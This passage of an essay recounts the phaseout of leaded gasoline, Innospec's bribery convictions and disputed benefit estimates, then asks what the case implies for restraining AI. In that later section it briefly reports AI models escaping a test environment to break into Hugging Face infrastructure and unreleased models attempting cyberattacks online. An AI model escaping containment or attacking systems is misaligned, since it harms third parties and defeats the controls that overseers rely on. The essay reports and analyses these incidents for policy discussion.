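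Their figure of ten years is an educated guess. Most of Latin America had finished before the PCFV became active there, though other agencies had helped some of those countries. Unleaded fuel was also becoming cheaper and easier to buy as more countries switched, so Africa would probably have given up lead eventually. But few of its nearly fifty countries had started when the push began, and all of them finished in under five years, which is difficult to explain without an organized effort. Some of the credit belongs to the people who arranged the Dakar meeting, many of whom went on to found the PCFV.

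The later EPA evaluation adds little on this question. It assumed from the start that the campaign had worked, and it drew on interviews with 41 people chosen for their involvement in the campaign or knowledge of it. It also acknowledged that nobody had thoroughly studied the PCFV's influence outside sub-Saharan Africa.

In 2005 the PCFV set 2008 as its target for the whole world, knowing that some countries would miss it. According to UNEP's *Global Elimination of Leaded Petrol*, six countries still sold leaded gasoline in January 2011: Afghanistan, North Korea, Myanmar, Iraq, Yemen and Algeria. The last three also sold unleaded.

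### The company that sold the lead

The main manufacturer of TEL never took part in the PCFV. Associated Octel, a British subsidiary of an American holding company, made the additive at Ellesmere Port in northwest England and changed its name to Innospec in 2006. In *Serious Fraud Office v Papachristos & Anor*, an appeal judgment, Fulford (2014) wrote that by 2001 the company was the only major manufacturer left. Its four principal customers were Iran, South Africa, Venezuela and Indonesia. TEL was very profitable, but lawyers in the case called it a "sunset industry". Prosecutors said the company's strategy was to prolong the use of lead as long as it could. They said it promoted its own lead-free additives only enough to avoid being left behind when lead was gone.

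In Indonesia, the company paid commissions to a local agent, who passed some of the money to officials. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2010) described the arrangements in a civil complaint. For 2000 and 2001, the company agreed to pay one official $40 a ton on TEL orders above 4,000 tons and $50 a ton on orders above 5,000, so he earned more when his country bought more TEL. The company owed him $261,055 for 2000 alone. It also sent $700,000 to a Swiss bank account in exchange for all the TEL business of Pertamina, the state oil company, from 2000 to 2003. According to A&O Shearman's *SEC v. Paul W. Jennings (D.D.C. 2011)*, the SEC alleged that one name for such payments was "the Lead Defense Fund".

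Figures for the Indonesian bribes vary widely. The SEC put them at $2.9 million, while The Independent's *British chemical firm Innospec fined for Indonesia bribes* reported more than $8.5 million. Fulford put the agent's total commissions at $11.7 million, on sales of about $170 million, and said the share used for bribery was unknown.

In Iraq, Innospec paid kickbacks of 10 percent on three contracts under the UN's Oil for Food program, which let a country under sanctions sell oil to buy essential supplies. The company kept bribing oil officials until 2007 and paid for one official's honeymoon in Thailand. In 2006 it paid its agent $105,000 to make an Iraqi field test of MMT fail. The agent reported that the test had failed "against all odds", and in January 2008 Iraq signed another long-term contract for TEL, but the contract collapsed because of the bribery.

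Innospec pleaded guilty in the United States and Britain on March 18, 2010. The British case covered Indonesia, so American prosecutors left those payments out of their charges, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. The company agreed to pay $40.2 million in total, in four parts that the SEC listed:

| Recipient | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| US Department of Justice, criminal fine | 14.1 |
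| UK Serious Fraud Office, criminal fine | 12.7 |
| SEC, surrendered profits | 11.2 |
| US Treasury's sanctions office | 2.2 |

According to the SEC, the company made about $60 million in profit on the contracts it won with bribes. The British judge called the fine he imposed "wholly inadequate", but he did not want to bankrupt the company and put innocent employees out of work.

Four executives were sentenced in August 2014. Dennis Kerrison, chief executive from 1996 to 2005, got four years in prison, which the Court of Appeal cut to three. His successor, Paul Jennings, got two years, and Miltiades Papachristos, a sales manager in Asia, got 18 months. David Turner, who had pleaded guilty and testified against his colleagues, got a suspended sentence. Indonesian courts convicted a Pertamina director and Innospec's agent, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *Innospec Ltd*.

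These cases prove that the company bribed officials to keep selling TEL, but they are weaker evidence of how long the bribes kept lead in gasoline. *Supersize me* (2014), a post on a bribery-law blog, quotes Judge Goymer as saying at sentencing that Indonesia's delay was "a direct consequence of the actions of the company". Kerrison's lawyers blamed Indonesia's inability to upgrade its refineries, and Goymer accepted that the change could not have happened overnight. Fulford called the refinery argument "essentially irrelevant" to the crime, so no court had to work out how much longer Indonesia used leaded gasoline because of the bribes. American prosecutors made a narrower claim, that the bribes led Indonesia to buy more TEL than it required. Indonesia switched to unleaded in 2005.

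The evidence from Iraq is weaker. Goymer said only that the executives had intended to sabotage the MMT test, "even if this result wasn't achieved". The evidence that they succeeded comes largely from their agent, who sent a bill for another $50,000 with his report. War and years of sanctions could also explain why Iraq still sold leaded gasoline in 2011.

### Algeria, and the lead that remains

In 2011 EPA's evaluators expected the last six countries to finish by 2013, and Innospec predicted that its sales of TEL for cars would end in 2012. Algeria took until July 2021. It produces its own oil and refines it at state-owned plants, so it could not switch to unleaded just by changing its import orders. It also sold unleaded alongside leaded, which gave drivers of newer cars the fuel they needed and probably made ending leaded sales less urgent. The most likely explanation for the delay is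 that the government waited until it had modernized its refineries, and the PCFV could only encourage it to move faster. Political upheaval had kept the PCFV out of some of the other remaining countries, but it seems a less likely cause in Algeria.

The 2021 milestone applies to ordinary road fuel. Small aircraft with piston engines still burned leaded gasoline in 2026. Innospec, the only remaining manufacturer of TEL that the evaluators knew of in 2011, has continued to supply that market. EPA determined in October 2023 that lead from these aircraft endangers public health. But a 2024 law requires American airports that already sold leaded aviation fuel to keep offering it through 2030, unless they can provide a suitable unleaded replacement sooner. Some racing cars also use leaded fuel.

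Some illegal road use may also continue. UNEP's declaration relies heavily on governments' own reports, and the evaluators noted in 2011 that illegal sales of TEL had been a problem.

### Is the phaseout worth $2.45 trillion a year?

UNEP says the end of leaded gasoline prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths and saves $2.45 trillion every year. The figures come from a 2011 study it commissioned from Peter Tsai and Thomas Hatfield of California State University, Northridge. Hatfield said the numbers in their first draft had seemed too high to them, but that other research supported their approach and leading experts had reviewed the work.

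Tsai and Hatfield reviewed existing estimates of the benefits of removing lead, most of them American, selected the ones they considered most accurate, and scaled them up by the ratio of world GDP to American GDP. They did not count deaths or measure blood lead country by country. Their method assumes that if removing lead is worth 4 percent of GDP in the United States, it is worth 4 percent of GDP everywhere. Their range was $1.74 trillion to $2.83 trillion, while the estimates they reviewed ran from $1 trillion to $6 trillion.

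But exposure depends on how much leaded fuel people burn and how close they live to traffic, and national income is a poor measure of both. Scaling by GDP also assigns most of the benefit to rich countries, nearly all of which had removed lead before the PCFV existed. The $2.45 trillion is therefore an estimate for the whole worldwide phaseout since the 1970s, and comparing it with the PCFV's $6 million budget greatly exaggerates what the campaign achieved.

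The total combines better health, higher earnings from higher IQ, and less violent crime, according to *LEAD Action News* (2013), the newsletter of The LEAD Group, an Australian campaign group. Crime is the most disputed of these. Lead can damage a child's developing brain, and American violent crime fell in the 1990s, about twenty years after lead in gasoline began to fall. The journalist Kevin Drum wrote in 2013 that lead might explain as much as 90 percent of the rise and fall in violent crime. However, policing, drug markets and much else changed over the same decades. In 2022 Anthony Higney, Nick Hanley and Mirko Moro pooled 24 studies and concluded that the literature overstates the effect, because studies that find a link are more likely to be published. Without the crime savings, the total would be smaller but would still include the gains in health and IQ.

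Campaigners and officials have also misreported some of the numbers. UN News' *Phase-out of leaded petrol brings huge health and cost benefits* reported 58 million crimes averted, but UNEP changed this to up to 58 million fewer men in prison. UNEP says the phaseout saves about 320 million IQ points a year, while the study's summary gives 300,000. The summary is probably wrong, since 320 million works out to a plausible two or three points for each child born.

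The evidence that leaded gasoline kills adults has improved since 2011. *The Effect of Leaded Gasoline on Elderly Mortality* used the exemption for American car racing as a natural experiment and found that leaded racing fuel raised the lead in people's blood and deaths among the elderly. It estimated the damage at more than $1,100 for each gram of lead added to fuel. This makes a large worldwide death toll more believable but does not confirm the figure of 1.2 million. The EPA cited the 2011 study in its evaluation of the PCFV but declined to endorse the study's findings.

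### How long each stage took

Technical work accounts for years of delay at several stages, but not for the half-century before the first American limits.

| Stage | Dates | Length | Main causes of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sale to first federal limits on lead | February 1923 to November 1973 | 51 years | Political: no federal power over additives until 1970, and research left to the industry |
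| First federal limits to the 0.1-gram limit | November 1973 to January 1986 | 12 years | Both: refinery changes and the slow replacement of old cars, but also lawsuits and postponements |
| PCFV launch to the end of leaded gasoline in sub-Saharan Africa | September 2002 to January 2006 | 3 years | Mostly political: persuading governments and coordinating the switch, with some refinery work |
| PCFV launch to Algeria's last sales | September 2002 to July 2021 | 19 years | Both: old refineries, upheaval in some countries, and governments that nobody could compel |

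## What does the case show about restraining AI?

Writers on AI often cite leaded gasoline, but nearly always to discuss how it reached the market. Few have asked what its phaseout implies for AI restraint, meaning deliberate efforts to slow, limit or stop the development or use of some kinds of AI. The phaseout is a reasonable precedent for restricting particular uses of AI but a poor one for halting the development of more capable systems, mainly because a country gained almost nothing by keeping lead in gasoline.

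### Lead as a warning

John Wentworth, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), discusses the case in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). He argues that engineers usually make things safe by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it, and that AI is most dangerous where this loop breaks down. The loop can break down when nobody knows what to look for. He imagines someone who asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator, then builds it and shares the plans without asking whether the design could also be used to make a bomb. His real example is leaded gasoline, which solved a real problem but whose harm would have shown up only in a test run for decades on a huge scale, which is more or less what its public use became.

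A commenter replied that the makers of leaded gasoline knew it was harmful and went ahead for the profits. The commenter is largely right about the warnings, since doctors had objected loudly by 1925. But Wentworth is right about the testing, because no quick test could have shown how serious the harm was. The federal study of 1926 found no recognizable illness, and good evidence of harm to children came half a century later.

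Another commenter objected that Wentworth treats trial and error as something that either works or fails, when it can work to varying degrees. The history of leaded gasoline supports this objection, since people eventually saw the problem and fixed it, but only after enormous harm.

In his essay *Mustard Gas, Dynamite, Leaded Gasoline, and A.I.* (2024, republished 2026), Andrew Miller blames leaded gasoline more on motive than on ignorance. He says its developers wanted a lucrative market, ignored their critics and persuaded everyone else to ignore them too. He concludes that people should listen to warnings about an AI system before it becomes widespread. He makes the choice between lead and ethanol in the 1920s look easier than it was, because he says little about ethanol's limited supply. He also draws no lesson from the phaseout, and his model for an international agreement on dangerous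 AI is instead mustard gas, which governments outlawed in 1925, eight years after its first use in war.

Lauren Weinstein, who runs an internet forum on privacy, made a similar complaint about motive in *AI and Gasoline* (2026). The piece likens the spread of generative AI to the sale of a known poison for profit and mentions the phaseout only in passing.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI and use leaded gasoline as an example of people playing down a catastrophic risk. The Guardian's reviewer answered that failed predictions of disaster are also common. This is a good objection to any argument based on a few remembered cases, because people tend to forget the warnings that came to nothing. The lead case is evidence that respectable experts sometimes dismiss a true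 warning, but not of how often warnings are true.

The blogger Scott Alexander reached a similar conclusion about AI in 2023 by comparing technology to a series of bets at good odds. A gambler should take many such bets, and will lose some, but should never stake everything on one. Alexander counted leaded gasoline among the losses that civilization could absorb, whereas building an AI that might destroy the world would stake everything. One reader replied that AI research is a million separate projects, so developers can make small bets and slow down if the results are bad. That works only if the early losses are small and visible, which Wentworth disputes.

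### The victims of delay

Opponents of precaution argue that waiting also kills people. Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer use self-driving cars to make this argument in the R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*. Congress failed to pass two bills in 2017 that would have helped such cars onto the road, and more than 278,000 people died in American traffic from 2018 to 2024. Frazier and Thierer concede that opponents of the bills aren't to blame for all those deaths, but warn of an "invisible graveyard" of people a delayed technology would have saved.

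Keeping tetraethyl lead off the market in 1925 would have cost little, because it would only have meant bulkier fuel blends or less efficient engines for a while. The EPA later found that the benefits of removing lead far exceeded the cost. Delaying an AI system that speeds up medical research could do far more harm, and we can't estimate how much from the history of gasoline.

But lead is a strong counterexample to the rule Frazier and Thierer draw from their case: "Real-world results, not speculative fears, must dictate governance." Kehoe asked for much the same thing in 1925, and the results took fifty years to arrive, partly because the industry paid for most of the research.

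### The phaseout as a precedent

The best-known collections of technological restraint leave out the leaded gasoline phaseout, though they seem the likeliest place to find it. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has described dozens of technologies that governments or companies delayed or abandoned, including nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological weapons and most of the nuclear weapons programs that states considered. Leaded gasoline is not among the cases in his essay on the subject. Katja Grace, a founder of the research group AI Impacts, has argued that slowing AI is more ordinary and more plausible than people in the field assume. Her group's catalog of restraint, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, covers geoengineering and nuclear power and lists the refrigerants known as CFCs as a case still to investigate, but it doesn't include lead.

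The omission is understandable, because most of these cases are technologies people chose not to build or use, while nearly every American car ran on leaded gasoline for half a century. That could make the phaseout a more impressive precedent. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an essay on AI regulation, argues that preventing an innovation is much easier than preventing the spread of one that already exists, because other countries can copy the design and see its benefits. By that reasoning, ending the use of leaded gasoline in every country was harder than canceling an atomic airplane.

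The fullest attempt to apply the lessons of the phaseout elsewhere concerns fossil fuels. When UNEP announced the end of leaded gasoline in August 2021, its director, Inger Andersen, said the same approach should help countries give up fossil fuels. *As World Celebrates End of Leaded Petrol* (Cullinan, 2021) reports the lessons she drew, including independent science, free media, clear goals and high-level political commitment. The history supports the lesson about independent science especially well. But lead was only an additive, and removing it left the cars, filling stations and oil business in place, whereas ending fossil fuels means replacing the gasoline too.

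Banning a particular use of AI is comparable to removing lead from gasoline. Halting the development of more capable systems would be a larger step, closer to giving up gasoline itself.

### Substitutes and measurement

Refiners could give up lead because they had other affordable sources of octane. Many individual uses of AI also have affordable substitutes. Miller gives the example of a system Amazon built to screen job applications, which learned to rate women lower from ten years of mostly male résumés. A company that gives up such a tool can pay people to read the résumés. A more capable general system has no comparable substitute, because buyers would want it for work that neither people nor current models can do at that price. The nearest substitute is to keep using existing models. That would preserve today's benefits and give up only future ones, but nobody can price those future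 benefits as EPA priced octane.

Lead was also unusually easy to measure, since laboratories could detect it in blood, teeth or snow. But nobody could tell which children had lost IQ points because of leaded gasoline, so regulators had to rely on studies of large groups.

Some AI failures are easier to trace than lead poisoning. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI disclosed the incident to the public and to European regulators. But outsiders still depend heavily on what the developer chooses to reveal, as they once depended on Ethyl for information about leaded gasoline.

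Slow, cumulative harm is harder to find. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, an essay on chemical regulation as a model for AI, compares a hiring system that rejects an applicant outright with one that consistently ranks certain applicants a little lower. The ranking may do as much damage but leaves much less evidence. The essay also notes that small changes to an AI model can alter how safe it is. Lead, by contrast, stayed the same substance, so a study from 1979 still applied in 1985.

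Nobody can measure a catastrophe from a future AI system in advance, so the legal history of lead is more useful here than the science. The *Ethyl* ruling let EPA act before anyone had proved harm, and a legislature could give an AI regulator the same power. But EPA had a long medical record of what lead does to the body, while the case for an AI catastrophe relies more on incidents in testing and on arguments about systems that nobody has built.

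### Producers and allies

By 2001 Innospec was the only major manufacturer of TEL. Governments ended leaded gasoline by banning it or no longer buying it, one country after another, rather than by closing Innospec's factory, even though a single factory seems like an ideal point of control. Having few producers made lead easier to track, but it also meant that one company would lose a great deal of business if sales ended.

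Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, but others follow closely. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that in early December 2026 the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Anyone with suitable hardware can run such a model, and its developer can't recall it.

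Computing power offers a better point of control, though it is becoming less effective. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models his company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. By a rough calculation, 10^26 operations would occupy 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a standard model in 2023 and 2024, for about three months. A government could detect a project of that size. But a rule that applied only above 10^26 operations would have missed most of those Claude models, and the threshold would have to fall as training methods improved.

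Lead's opponents also had powerful allies with money at stake, chiefly GM and the refiners that had already bought octane equipment. Some AI companies have asked for restraint too. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* reports that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development of the most advanced AI after several incidents in which unreleased models got onto the internet and attempted cyberattacks.

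Anthropic's and OpenAI's interests are less firmly aligned with restraint than GM's were. GM made its money from cars and could sell more of them without lead, while Anthropic and OpenAI make their money from the product that would be restrained. The refiners' equipment paid off only if the lead limits stayed, whereas an AI company's data centers pay off if people use more AI. The closest match to the refiners would be an AI company that had already paid for strong safeguards and wanted a law to make its rivals pay for them too. That company would have reason to support safety rules, but not necessarily a halt.

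American companies' commitments so far fit this pattern. On September 29, 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for internal controls on models, a dedicated safety team, an external auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. The companies were already following several of these practices (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). They have since agreed to hire their auditors by December 31 and to have minimum standards in place by the end of January 2027. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

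None of this requires a company to stop or slow anything. The closest parallel in the history of lead is the 1926 plan that left Ethyl to monitor the workers who handled its additive. An outside auditor is better than that, but the company still hires the auditor. The lead limits that worked were set by law, and even those had to be enforced.

### Rivals, copies and time

Leaded gasoline was slightly cheaper, but it made children sicker in the countries that kept it, so each country gained by switching whatever the others did. This explains how the PCFV could succeed without a treaty or any power to punish. It could trust what governments reported because a government that lied would mostly harm its own people.

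A country that refused to join a halt on AI might gain a great deal. Frazier and Thierer say it would be disastrous for the United States if China raced ahead, and a model that can break into secure systems has obvious military value. Miller's dynamite example fits this better than his lead example. The Prussians had dynamite in 1870 and used it against French fortifications, while the French were still arranging licenses to produce it. Unlike the PCFV, a halt would therefore need an agreement between the leading powers, with inspections that each trusted.

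Once production of leaded gasoline stops, drivers use up what is left within weeks or months, although the lead already in the soil remains. A downloadable AI model, by contrast, is a file that people can copy indefinitely. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* cites law professor Jonathan Zittrain's comparison of AI to asbestos, which builders put out of sight in many places and which is very hard to clean up. The ease of copying is an argument against trying to withdraw existing models, but not against a halt on new ones, because no copies of those exist yet.

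The world took 98 years to get from the first sale of leaded gasoline to the last, and the damage, though grim, never threatened civilization. People disagree sharply about how much time there will be to restrain AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI spreads slowly in areas where safety is critical, which would give people a chance to notice mistakes. That is plausible for hospitals and courts, but slow adoption is less reassuring in the case of the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during testing, before any customer had adopted the AI.

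### Restricting a use and halting development

Several uses of AI meet most of the conditions that helped countries phase out leaded gasoline. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* names discriminatory hiring tools, police facial recognition, companion chatbots aimed at children and programs that fabricate intimate images of real people. It argues that measuring the effects of narrower systems is feasible, and that companies have used the difficulty of measuring the most advanced systems to divert attention from that task. Employers and police forces managed without these tools until recently. A country that bans companion chatbots for children gives up no military advantage, and it benefits even if its neighbors don't ban them.

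Such bans would still be harder to write than a limit on lead. The same model can serve both banned and harmless uses, and restricting what a program may generate raises questions of free expression that restricting a fuel additive did not. People would also use downloaded models to evade the bans.

Evasion matters much less for a ban of this kind than for a halt. The American phasedown worked even though some drivers put leaded gasoline in cars that required unleaded, because the harm from lead is roughly proportional to the amount people take in. Likewise, if most employers stopped using a biased hiring tool, most of the applicants it would have harmed would be spared. The halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want is meant to prevent even one superintelligent system from being built, so it would fail if one developer in any country went ahead.
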